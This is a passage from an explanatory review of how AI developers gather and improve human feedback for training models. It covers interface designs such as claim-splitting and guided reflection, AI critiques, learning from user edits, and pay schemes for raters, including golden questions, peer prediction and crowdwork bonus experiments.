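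The simple model predicted people's preferences better, even with the same number of images. If rating each quality takes as much effort as rating the overall impression, the detailed approach also takes up to 12 times as much effort per image. Detailed feedback helped in a second experiment with artificial preferences, where the researchers knew exactly which qualities mattered.

The likely problem is that a list of qualities leaves things out. Someone may reject a picture of an owl for a T-shirt because it has too many thin lines to print well. If nobody asks about thin lines, a model trained on the overall rating can still learn that they matter, but a model that must base its score on the listed qualities cannot. Collins and colleagues also used AI models to score the specific qualities, so the experiment does not show how well detailed ratings from people would have worked.

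The same risk applies to a chatbot's preset reasons. A developer can use them to learn why people dislike an answer, but should also keep the overall vote, since the real reason may not be on the list. Frik and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which feedback on particular parts of a system was more useful for training than feedback on the whole output, and a combination of several kinds worked best.

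### Splitting answers into claims

Long answers are hard to compare because a rater has to remember the first while reading the second. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed a screen that shows both answers as short claims. GPT-4 splits up the sentences, so that "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. Another model estimates how relevant each claim is to the question, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines labelled with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers. Raters can select a keyword to see all the related claims (*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, 2026) or return to the full text.

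In a trial of the DxHF interface, 160 paid participants without special expertise chose the more helpful answer in each of ten pairs, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side screen. Their choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. The gain was larger, 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 people who were not always completely certain of their choices. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

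The 4.7-point improvement cuts the number of votes needed to detect a preference by about half. Guessing would match half the labels, so DxHF raised the margin over guessing from 11.6 points to 16.3, and the number of votes needed falls with the square of that margin. If an ordinary comparison takes longer than about 20 seconds, DxHF takes less time overall, even though each vote takes longer.

This estimate is rough because chance could plausibly explain much of the improvement (p = 0.03) and everyone judged pairs from the same set of ten. The HH-RLHF labels are also an imperfect standard because they are noisy. Nobody trained a reward model on the new choices to test whether the extra agreement was useful.

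DxHF saves raters some searching and remembering, but it doesn't show them which claims are true. The researchers removed questions that required specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, so the trial provides evidence about raters with limited attention but not about those with limited knowledge. They also excluded people who spent less than ten seconds per response, whose results might have shown whether the design helps raters in the greatest hurry. Shi and colleagues say DxHF is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, because these depend on the whole text.

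The software can also introduce errors. GPT-4 sometimes changes the wording of a claim, and the relevance model may fade an important one. In an answer about backing up photos, for example, the model might treat a warning that the script skips duplicate file names as a side issue and show it in pale grey. Every rater would see the same faded warning, so many could make the same mistake. The full text remains available, but one participant warned that people might rely on the claims without reading it.

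### Critiques written by AI

An AI-written critique can give raters knowledge they lack. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues usually wrote simple tests, which many faulty programs passed. A critic model could provide harder tests. For the owner of the backup script, one such test could be to run it on two folders that each contain a photo called IMG_001.

The danger is that raters will accept a wrong critique. Suppose people pick the better of two programs 60% of the time on their own, and a critic picks it 85% of the time. Suppose also that people follow the critic 80% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves.

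| | One rater is right | Majority of 101 raters is right |
|---|---|---|
| Without a critic, independent errors | 60% | 98% |
| With the critic | 80% | 85% |

The critic makes each person more accurate but the large group less accurate, because it leads people to make the same mistakes instead of scattered ones. When the critic is wrong, only 12% of raters choose correctly. The comparison overstates the accuracy of unaided groups, whose members often share errors too, but it shows why a trial of critiques should measure accuracy separately on the questions the critic gets wrong.

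A critique is safer if people can check it. If a critic only warns that a script "may lose data", the rater has to decide whether to believe it. If the critic also suggests a test with two folders of photos, the rater can run it and will know the warning was wrong if all the photos survive. This works less well for medical or legal advice, which a layperson can't quickly test. Critics may also have the weaknesses of the AI judges that Tripathi and colleagues managed to distract, so a persuasive answer could fool both the critic and the rater.

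### Helping people work out what they want

Some raters know enough but have not yet formed an opinion. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a guided conversation that helps people form one. In the first study, 21 participants watched a character in a simple computer game pick apples and collect rubbish on a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. They had to teach an AI system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour.

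The system showed each person a few varied clips and asked whether the character was being respectful, and why. It then guessed which features mattered to that person and suggested others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper on the same studies, gives an example in which the system guesses that respect means staying in one's own orchard, then asks whether helping to collect rubbish matters too. Participants could revise their earlier answers. The system then asked about a clip it found hard to classify. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new clips.

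A second study, with nine participants, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to endanger. In both studies, the researchers compared the method with a similar one that collected explanations but had no guided reflection. They also trained small conventional models on 30 plain labels from each person.

| | Respect in the apple game | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
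| Accuracy with guided conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a personal model trained on 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Average length of the conversation | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |

Reflection helped in both studies, but in the driving study plain labels worked much better. Participants took about 12 minutes to label 50 dilemmas, so labeling 30 would have taken about seven minutes, less than half as long as the conversation. In the apple game, a model trained on everyone's pooled labels was right only 48% of the time, which suggests that people meant different things by respect. The conversation seems most useful when people disagree and each can judge only a few examples.

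Participants labelled the test examples after their conversation with the system, and some said in interviews that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The system may therefore have predicted their views more accurately partly because it had influenced them. This influence could be a benefit if the suggestions reminded people of something they cared about, or a source of bias if people adopted whatever the system mentioned.

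Blair and colleagues measured how well the reward models matched people's labels, but did not test the models on a chat assistant. Few users would talk for 16 minutes about one answer, but they might spend that long once to set up an assistant they use every day, since the result would apply to many later answers.

### Learning from users' edits

People who use an assistant to draft an email or a report often correct the draft, which provides feedback without a separate form. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treat the edited text as the winner of a comparison with the original. The edit does not have to be perfect. It only has to be an improvement, on average. They express its quality as:

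R(edit) − R(draft) ≥ α × (R(best) − R(draft)) − ξ

R is the value of a text to the user, α is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and ξ allows for edits that fall short of this or make the text worse. If a draft is worth 4 points, the best possible text 10 and the edit 5.5, the user has made a quarter of the possible improvement, so α is 0.25. The researchers prove a limit on how far the assistant's drafts fall below the best possible text:

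average shortfall ≤ (average ξ + average ranking loss)/α

The ranking loss measures how much value is lost when the model ranks its own draft above the user's better version. If users make only half as much of the possible improvement, the limit doubles. But the model can still learn a great deal from small edits if they usually improve the text and it learns to recognise the improvement.

In tests of the method, an AI model acted as the expert user. Training on its small improvements produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the untrained model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% after training on choices between two of the assistant's own summaries. For general assistant answers, the figures were 59% and 54%. Results were almost the same when the simulated user sometimes made answers worse, even though it eventually did so in more than 35% of its edits to summaries and 45% of its edits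 to assistant answers. These errors were probably mild, because the simulated user submitted a worse answer only when none of its attempts beat the draft, and then it chose the best attempt.

However, the comparison gives edits an advantage, because they let the assistant learn by imitating the expert model's writing. Each "edit" in these tests was a completely new answer by the expert, chosen because it was slightly better than the original. When the assistant learned from choices between its own answers, it never saw the expert's writing. In separate tests the expert rewrote only the last few words, and the assistant still improved.

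Real users also edit for reasons that don't apply to anyone else. Someone may delete a polite opening because the email is to a sibling, and an assistant that learned from this would become too curt with strangers. Tucker and colleagues suggest using edits to personalise an assistant, which would avoid some of this problem. Users' lack of knowledge is a harder problem, since people cannot correct an error they don't notice. They may also introduce errors, as when a non-programmer deletes a safety check that looks unnecessary. However, the method usually learns nothing from a draft that the user cannot improve, so it does not treat a lack of edits as approval or disapproval.

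### Less effort or more thought

None of these trials measured whether more people gave feedback, and only some trained a model on the result.

| Design | Source of the judgements | Benefit measured | Extra time | Trained on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer thumbs form | 13 eBay users | Easier to understand | Not measured | Nothing |
| Comparisons instead of ratings | GPT-3.5 | Better in one of two tests | Not measured | Reward model |
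| Separate scores for image qualities | AI models | None for real preferences | Not measured | Reward model |
| Answers split into claims | 160 paid raters | 4.7 points more accurate | 18 seconds per comparison | Nothing |
| Guided conversation | 30 participants | 9 and 12 points more accurate | 16 to 18 minutes in total | Personal reward models |
| Edits | AI model | Better answers than from choices | Assumed to be none | Assistant |

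An easier or more prominent feedback form could get more votes and still make the data worse. Suppose a small thumb icon gets 1,000 votes, of which 10% are careless. A pop-up adds another 2,000, but 70% of these are careless because people want to close it. The value of a set of votes is roughly its size multiplied by the square of the attentive share, so the original 1,000 votes are worth about 810 attentive ones, while all 3,000, half of them careless, are worth about 750.

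The developer can avoid this loss by recording where each vote came from and giving the pop-up votes less weight, which raises the total value to about 990. The pop-up votes may be worth more than that if they come from people who would otherwise have given no feedback, because they could then reduce non-response bias.

Designs that encourage thought have the opposite problem, since each extra step gives people another chance to leave. If only patient or enthusiastic users open a claim-by-claim view, their judgements may be more accurate but less representative. Someone paid by the hour can easily spend eighteen more seconds on each comparison, but a person who only wanted a substitute for buttermilk has little reason to.

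## Paying and motivating raters: contract models and trials

A company that hires people to compare answers wants them to read both, but it sees only which one they choose. Tapping at random takes far less effort than reading, so a rater who is paid the same either way has a reason to tap. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) wants careful ratings, but the rater (the agent) has to put in the effort, so the company has to tie pay to something it can observe.

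### What each side wants

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. They write the two sides' interests as:

rater's benefit = G(w) − E(η)

company's benefit = μ(η) − w

Here w is the rater's pay, G is how much the rater values that pay, E is how much the effort burdens the rater, and μ is what careful data is worth to the company. Each extra dollar means slightly less to the rater than the last, so the rater prefers certain pay to uncertain pay with the same average. Each increase in care is at least as hard as the last, and each improvement in the data is worth no more to the company than the last. The rater must also be at least as well off taking the job as turning it down.

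If the company could see η, it would pay for the level of care that left it best off after compensating the rater. That level can be below 100%, and is about 94% with the functions in the researchers' simulations, because paying for care on the last few comparisons would cost the company more than that care is worth.

In practice the company checks n comparisons and bases pay on the results. A check is informative if careful raters pass it much more often than careless ones. The researchers express the chance of passing as:

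P(pass) = (1 + cη)/2

Someone who always guesses passes half the time. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how much care improves the odds.

### Checking raters against experts or against themselves

The usual check, comparing a rater's choice with an expert's, works badly on matters of taste. If a careful rater and the expert each independently have a 70% chance of preferring answer A, they agree only 58% of the time. In that case c is 0.16, and a rater who is careful half the time agrees with the expert 54% of the time.

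Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer both times. If a careful rater does so 95% of the time, c is 0.9, and a half-careful rater does so 72.5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing the careful rater and at most a 5% chance of passing the half-careful one, a company would need about 950 expert checks or about 17 repeated pairs.

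The researchers used four real preference datasets to estimate how difficult expert checks would be. On three of them, even an ideal checker would need roughly 100 to 500 samples to assess one rater reasonably well. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week and is assessed weekly, experts could have to redo a few hundred of those comparisons each week. The researchers point out that a company that can afford that many expert judgements could use the experts as raters.

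Repeated pairs measure only consistency, and a rater can be consistent without reading. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes every time, as does a non-programmer who prefers the same faulty script both times. In the model, anyone who is not careful chooses at random, so it leaves out these raters. Careful raters may also be less consistent than the model requires, given how differently people in PRISM scored identical exchanges. A rater who remembers the first choice can repeat it without thinking again.

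### How close pay can come to the ideal

The main result of *How Humans Help LLMs* concerns how much worse off the company is than if it could see the rater's care directly. The answer depends on how it turns checks into pay. Under a binary contract, the rater gets one bonus for reaching a pass mark. Under a linear contract, the rater gets a little more for each check passed. As the number of checks n grows, the shortfalls shrink in proportion to:

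binary contract: 1/√(I · n · log n)

linear contract: 1/(I · n)

The Fisher information I measures how much one check reveals about the rater's care, and here equals c²/(1 − c²η²). Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter with a linear contract but only to about 44% with a single bonus. The researchers prove that no contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one, but the proof does not show which is better when a company can make only a few checks.

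The shortfall arises because careful raters sometimes fail checks through bad luck, and raters who dislike risk want extra pay for accepting that chance. If raters cared only about their average pay, a suitable linear contract would eliminate the shortfall.

Better checks help under either contract. At 94% care, one repeated pair in the example above provides about a hundred times as much information as one expert check. These results come from theory and simulation, and the researchers did not test the contracts on paid raters.

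### A bonus for golden questions

A company can also pay a bonus for getting enough golden questions right. Suppose a careful rater is right on 90% of them and a careless one on 50%, and the bonus requires at least 8 out of 10. The careful rater earns it 93% of the time and the careless one 5.5% of the time, so being careful raises the chance of a bonus by 87.5 percentage points. If a rater values the effort of being careful throughout the job at $4, the bonus must exceed $4/0.875, or about $4.57, to make that effort worthwhile.

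That calculation allows only two choices, full care or none. Real raters can also skim some of the questions, which may be a better deal. Suppose care becomes harder to keep up the more of it a rater takes, so that being careful on half the questions costs $1 and on all of them costs $4. With a $4.57 bonus, the rater's options are:

| Questions judged carefully | Cost of effort | Chance of the bonus | Average gain |
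|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5.5% | $0.25 |
| Half | $1.00 | 38% | $0.75 |
| 70% | $1.96 | 62% | $0.86 |
| All | $4.00 | 93% | $0.25 |

The rater's best choice is to be careful about 70% of the time, and full care becomes best only when the bonus reaches about $11.60. When a rater is nearly certain to pass, taking a little less care hardly changes the odds, so the rater cuts back until the risk of failing becomes noticeable. This is also why adding checks improves a single bonus so slowly.

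Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the theory to a wider range of checks and conclude that test questions should have clear answers, because a careful person can fail a question on which opinion is evenly split. They add that test questions should look like ordinary ones, or raters will take care only when they spot a test.

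The researchers find such questions by using an existing reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then keeping the pairs on which it is most confident. In most of the six datasets, the model's predictions matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. The method is cheap, but it can preserve the reward model's faults. If the model is confident that a long wrong answer beats a short correct one, a rater who notices the error is penalised. The researchers suggest having experts review the selection, which should catch some of these cases.

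They tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Their choices on two of the pairs determined a bonus worth half the basic pay. For 45 people, these two were golden questions that looked like ordinary ones. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The remaining seven pairs had fairly clear answers and were used to measure each person's accuracy.

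| | Accuracy of people who passed both checks | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated good raters from worse ones more sharply, as the theory predicts, but a difference of four points could easily be chance when each person judged only seven other pairs. Two questions are also a weak test, since someone who guesses will pass both a quarter of the time. More importantly, the researchers offered everyone the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful. It shows only that golden questions can help identify careful people.

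Clear questions are also a poor test of a rater's knowledge. A rater may easily see that instructions for smuggling weapons are worse than a refusal, yet be unable to judge whether a tax answer is correct. To test knowledge, a company needs difficult golden questions with answers that experts have settled, and these cost much more to produce.

### When a chatbot can earn the bonus

Accuracy bonuses are less effective when raters can copy answers from a good chatbot. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that such bonuses can become prohibitively expensive when workers get nearly perfect AI suggestions.

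The golden-question example shows why. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of the questions correctly, and a person who checks its answers carefully gets 97% right. Someone who copies the chatbot has a 98.8% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 right, and the careful person has a 99.7% chance. Checking now raises the chance of earning the bonus by less than one percentage point, so the bonus would have to be about $458 to make $4 of effort worthwhile. Requiring a perfect score lowers that to about $29, still more than six times the original bonus.

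Yet those two extra points of accuracy may be the main reason to employ a person. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes a payment scheme to avoid the problem. A simpler precaution is to choose golden questions that current chatbots get wrong, though the company would have to keep replacing the questions as chatbots improve.

### Paying for agreement with other raters

Golden questions need a known right answer, so they do not work when raters choose between two poems about a goldfish. A company could instead pay raters for agreeing with the majority, but someone who prefers the less popular poem would earn more by lying. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that also use other raters' votes, but in ways designed to reward honest answers.

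Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for comparisons. It takes three answers and three raters. The first rater compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. If the first rater says that A is better, the payment (in dollars, for illustration) depends on what the other two say:

| Votes of the other two raters | Order they imply | Payment to the first rater |
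|---|---|---|
| C beats B, and A beats C | A, C, B | $2 bonus |
| B beats C, and C beats A | B, C, A | $2 penalty |
| C wins both, or loses both | Unclear for A and B | $0 |

If the first rater says B is better, the bonus and the penalty are swapped. The rule works because a rater who thinks A is better than B has reason to expect A to do well against a third answer and B to do badly.

Suppose the three answers have a true order and careful raters get each pair right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When everyone is careful, each rater earns an average of 24 cents per comparison. A rater who guesses earns nothing on average, whether the others are careful or also guessing. The company can multiply all the payments if 24 cents is too little to cover the effort, and can add a flat $2 so that nobody owes money.

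Chen and colleagues prove that voting honestly is the best response when everyone else does, and that no other stable strategy shared by everyone pays more, although everyone reversing their votes would pay just as well. To test the rule, they took 249 people's existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi and calculated what each person would have earned. More than 75% would have made money with their real rankings, compared with about half if all the votes had been random.

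No money changed hands, so the test does not show how people behave when they know the rule. The researchers also chose a fairly uniform group for the main test, made up of 249 women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same parts of Japan, who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. The theory assumes that raters have similar tastes, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may fail when opinion is polarised. For example, someone who loves new gadgets may do better by lying if the other two raters value reliability.

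Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove that an even simpler rule can work. Raters rank several answers and earn money for each pair they put in the same order as another randomly chosen rater. Paying for agreement usually risks encouraging people to hide unusual opinions. For example, a reviewer who expects colleagues to call nearly every paper acceptable may call a weak one acceptable too. Rankings reduce this temptation because, before reading the answers, a rater has no reason to expect colleagues to favour the first over the second. After reading them, the rater's own judgement is the best guess about how colleagues will rank them.

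Honest ranking also improves a rater's chance of earning at least a given amount, whatever that amount is, so it should appeal to people who dislike risk. This requires each honest comparison to be more likely to match a colleague's than to contradict it. Someone who likes blunt answers and knows that most colleagues prefer gentle ones fails this condition and would earn more by pretending to like gentle ones.

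### When raters agree for the wrong reason

Raters can also agree without reading. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses students who grade one another's essays as its main example. The students can see an essay's length, formatting and some of its grammar at a glance. If they all grade by length, they agree perfectly and avoid the work of reading.

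Under the three-answer rule, raters who all choose the longer answer never contradict one another, so they never pay the penalty and earn an average of 67 cents per comparison. The careful raters in the example do more work and earn 24 cents. Raters don't have to conspire for this to happen, because once each of them believes that the others choose by length, doing the same is more profitable.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects all payment rules that use only the raters' reports and require no advance knowledge of how their judgements are distributed. No such rule can guarantee that honest, careful work always pays everyone at least as well as every other stable arrangement. In some earlier experiments with peer prediction, people reported truthfully, but in one they settled on uninformative answers.

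Ignorance can have the same effect even when no rater is acting strategically. If most raters cannot program and sincerely approve of the faulty backup script, peer prediction pays them for agreeing and penalises the programmer who found the bug. Peer prediction can get raters to report what they think, but this does not help when most of them are mistaken in the same way.

Gao and colleagues recommend a different solution when some trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, are available. The organiser pays raters for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on a random sample of the work and pays a flat amount for the rest. Suppose raters value the extra effort of being careful at 10 cents per comparison, the evaluator checks one comparison in ten, and careful raters agree with the evaluator 80% of the time and careless ones 50%. A bonus of about $3.33 for each agreement is then enough to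 make care worthwhile.

The researchers prove that adding peer prediction on the unchecked work increases the number of checks needed, for all the suitable peer-prediction rules they knew of. With spot checks alone, a rater doesn't need to guess what colleagues are doing. The researchers had already used such a scheme for grading in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well. However, the expert must be a good judge of the work, and on matters of taste the company faces the same weak agreement that made expert checks so inefficient.

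### What bonuses did for paid crowds

Experiments on crowd workers show smaller and less regular effects than one might expect from the models. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Workers who received more also thought the work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them more.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling errors. Some workers got no bonus, some got an extra dollar regardless of performance, and some got the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found. The researchers also told half the workers that finding just one error would earn them the basic pay.

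Without that guarantee, workers offered the conditional bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those with no bonus. That is 6.5% of the errors in the article, for a bonus twice the basic pay. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more, but the conditional bonus cost less because the researchers did not have to pay it to everyone.

With the guarantee, workers who had no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors, and those who had the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers normally fear having bad work rejected, which would cost them their pay and hurt their reputation on the site. If so, ordinary pay already acts partly as a bonus for quality. This fear may also explain why the unconditional dollar helped, since it gave workers more to lose. Chatbot users have no such fear, so they lack this incentive when they give a thumbs-up.

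The size of a bonus may matter only up to a point. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, bonus size alone changed neither quality nor effort, although changing the size between two similar tasks affected both. Ho and colleagues note that the smallest bonus in that study was four cents on top of one cent of base pay, so workers may already have been doing their best. The study also had no group without a bonus for comparison.

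Ho and colleagues tried bonuses on four tasks. The bonuses helped on tasks where people who spent longer did better work, but not on the others, so the researchers suggest checking for this relationship before offering a bonus. An AI company could easily check by recording how long raters take and comparing that with their accuracy on golden questions.

Comparing a summary with its source would probably pass this test, but judging a chemistry answer without knowing chemistry probably would not. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues already earned more for correct verdicts, and a larger bonus might not have led them to write harder test cases.

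Some experimental evidence also supports tying pay to other people's answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Horton, Chen and Shaw, compared social, financial and mixed incentives for Mechanical Turk workers. According to the results quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers with no special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and the two best schemes each added almost half a correct answer. One punished workers for disagreeing with others, and the other used Bayesian Truth Serum, a form of peer prediction in which people also predict how others will answer.

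The social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. The financial ones worked, though Ho and colleagues report that the bonuses were only about three cents on a base payment of 30 cents. Workers may have responded less to the money than to being asked to think about what others would say, which could make them reread the question. An AI company could ask raters to predict others' answers without paying for it, though in the study the question came with a financial incentive.

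### Telling raters what they did wrong

Money gives raters a reason to try harder, but they also need to know what good work looks like. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. The annotators wrote test conversations with an AI assistant that answers from retrieved documents, chose the relevant passages and corrected the assistant's replies. Seven of them worked at IBM, like the researchers, and could ask the researchers questions directly. The other 40 worked for an outside company, and all their questions and feedback went through an intermediary.

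In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy for the assistant. The researchers then met with the internal group to explain what they wanted, and revised the written instructions for the external group.

| Average per conversation | Internal annotators | External annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected replies, pilot | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Corrected replies, after feedback | 7.0 | 3.0 |
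| Different relevant passages, pilot | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Different relevant passages, after feedback | 17.1 | 7.3 |

The groups started close together and then moved far apart, as one would expect if direct feedback helped. Part of the gap comes from conversation length, since the internal group's later conversations averaged 7.6 exchanges and the external group's averaged 4.2. Per exchange, the internal group corrected about 0.9 replies and the external group 0.7.

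The internal annotators later reviewed the conversations and accepted 87% of their own group's and 69% of the external group's, even though the outside company had already rejected 309 of its first 800. They also accepted 72% of a set written entirely by an AI model, though this set drew on a narrower range of passages. They may have favoured their own group's way of working.

The study cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of pay and experience. The internal annotators earned an hourly wage, while the external ones earned a fixed amount per accepted conversation, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. Most of the internal group took at least an hour per conversation, compared with 30 to 45 minutes for the external group. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, but 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than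 three. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

Writing a conversation also differs from choosing between two answers, but feedback could plausibly help with choices too when raters have misunderstood an instruction. A company could tell raters which golden questions they got wrong and why, as long as it then replaced those questions. Unlike a bonus, an explanation of why a script loses photos may teach a rater to look for the same fault elsewhere.

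### Rewarding people who use the assistant

Ordinary users are harder to motivate than contractors. They have no job to lose, and a company cannot easily insert golden questions (ones with known answers) into users' own conversations. The paid trials may also be a poor guide to how users would respond to a reward.

A reward for voting could still reduce non-response bias. In the earlier example, model A satisfied 80% of its users and model B 75%, but B won because its satisfied users voted twice as often. Suppose a small reward, the same for a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, brings in votes from another 20% of every group.

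| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share without a reward | 44.4% | 54.5% |
| With a reward, if the new votes are honest | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| With a reward, if the new votes are random | 49.5% | 50.5% |

Honest new votes rank the models correctly and bring both scores close to their true values, while random votes leave the worse model ahead. In this example, the better model, A, ranks first as long as no more than about 82% of the new votes are random, so a reward can help correct the ranking even if most people who respond to it barely read the answers. This assumes that the reward attracts satisfied and dissatisfied users equally. A coupon for the assistant's paid version would attract fewer dissatisfied users, because people who dislike the assistant have little use for it.

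Developers need a way to check how carefully users rate answers without relying on questions with known answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users two answers to their own question, one from a model known to be better than the other. A user who usually prefers the better model's answers is probably paying attention, and the developer can give that user's votes more weight. If careful users prefer the better model's answer 80% of the time, about 15 comparisons would usually be enough to tell a careful user from one who chooses at random.

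This lets a developer judge votes on questions that nobody else will see, which reliability methods based on agreement cannot do. But the better model does not always write the better answer, and a user may prefer its answers only because they are longer or friendlier. The method also filters votes but gives users no reason to vote, and few will make 15 comparisons unless the assistant keeps asking.

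Volunteers will do demanding work without pay. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers under several pay schemes on a difficult task, and found that employers can use pay to trade quality for speed. This is often a bad trade for rating, since a company with millions of users already gets plenty of quick votes. Volunteers are also an unusual group. OpenAssistant's contributors, for example, were mostly young and male.

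Leaderboards may make this worse. They usually count contributions, so people win by voting often, and they appeal to people who enjoy competing. Free access, which WildChat offered, may attract a wider group, but it gives people no reason to judge the answers carefully.

Rewards for effort can also exclude people whose views are already scarce. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that such rewards may disadvantage contributors with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task. If busy people and beginners fail the checks and stop voting, the remaining votes will be more careful but come from a narrower group.

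The most natural reward for voting may be a better assistant. If a user's votes change only that user's assistant, careless votes make its answers worse, so the user has a reason to vote carefully without being paid or tested. This works best for qualities the user can see, such as tone, length and level of detail. It doesn't protect against errors the user never notices, and a user who enjoys flattery would get more of it.
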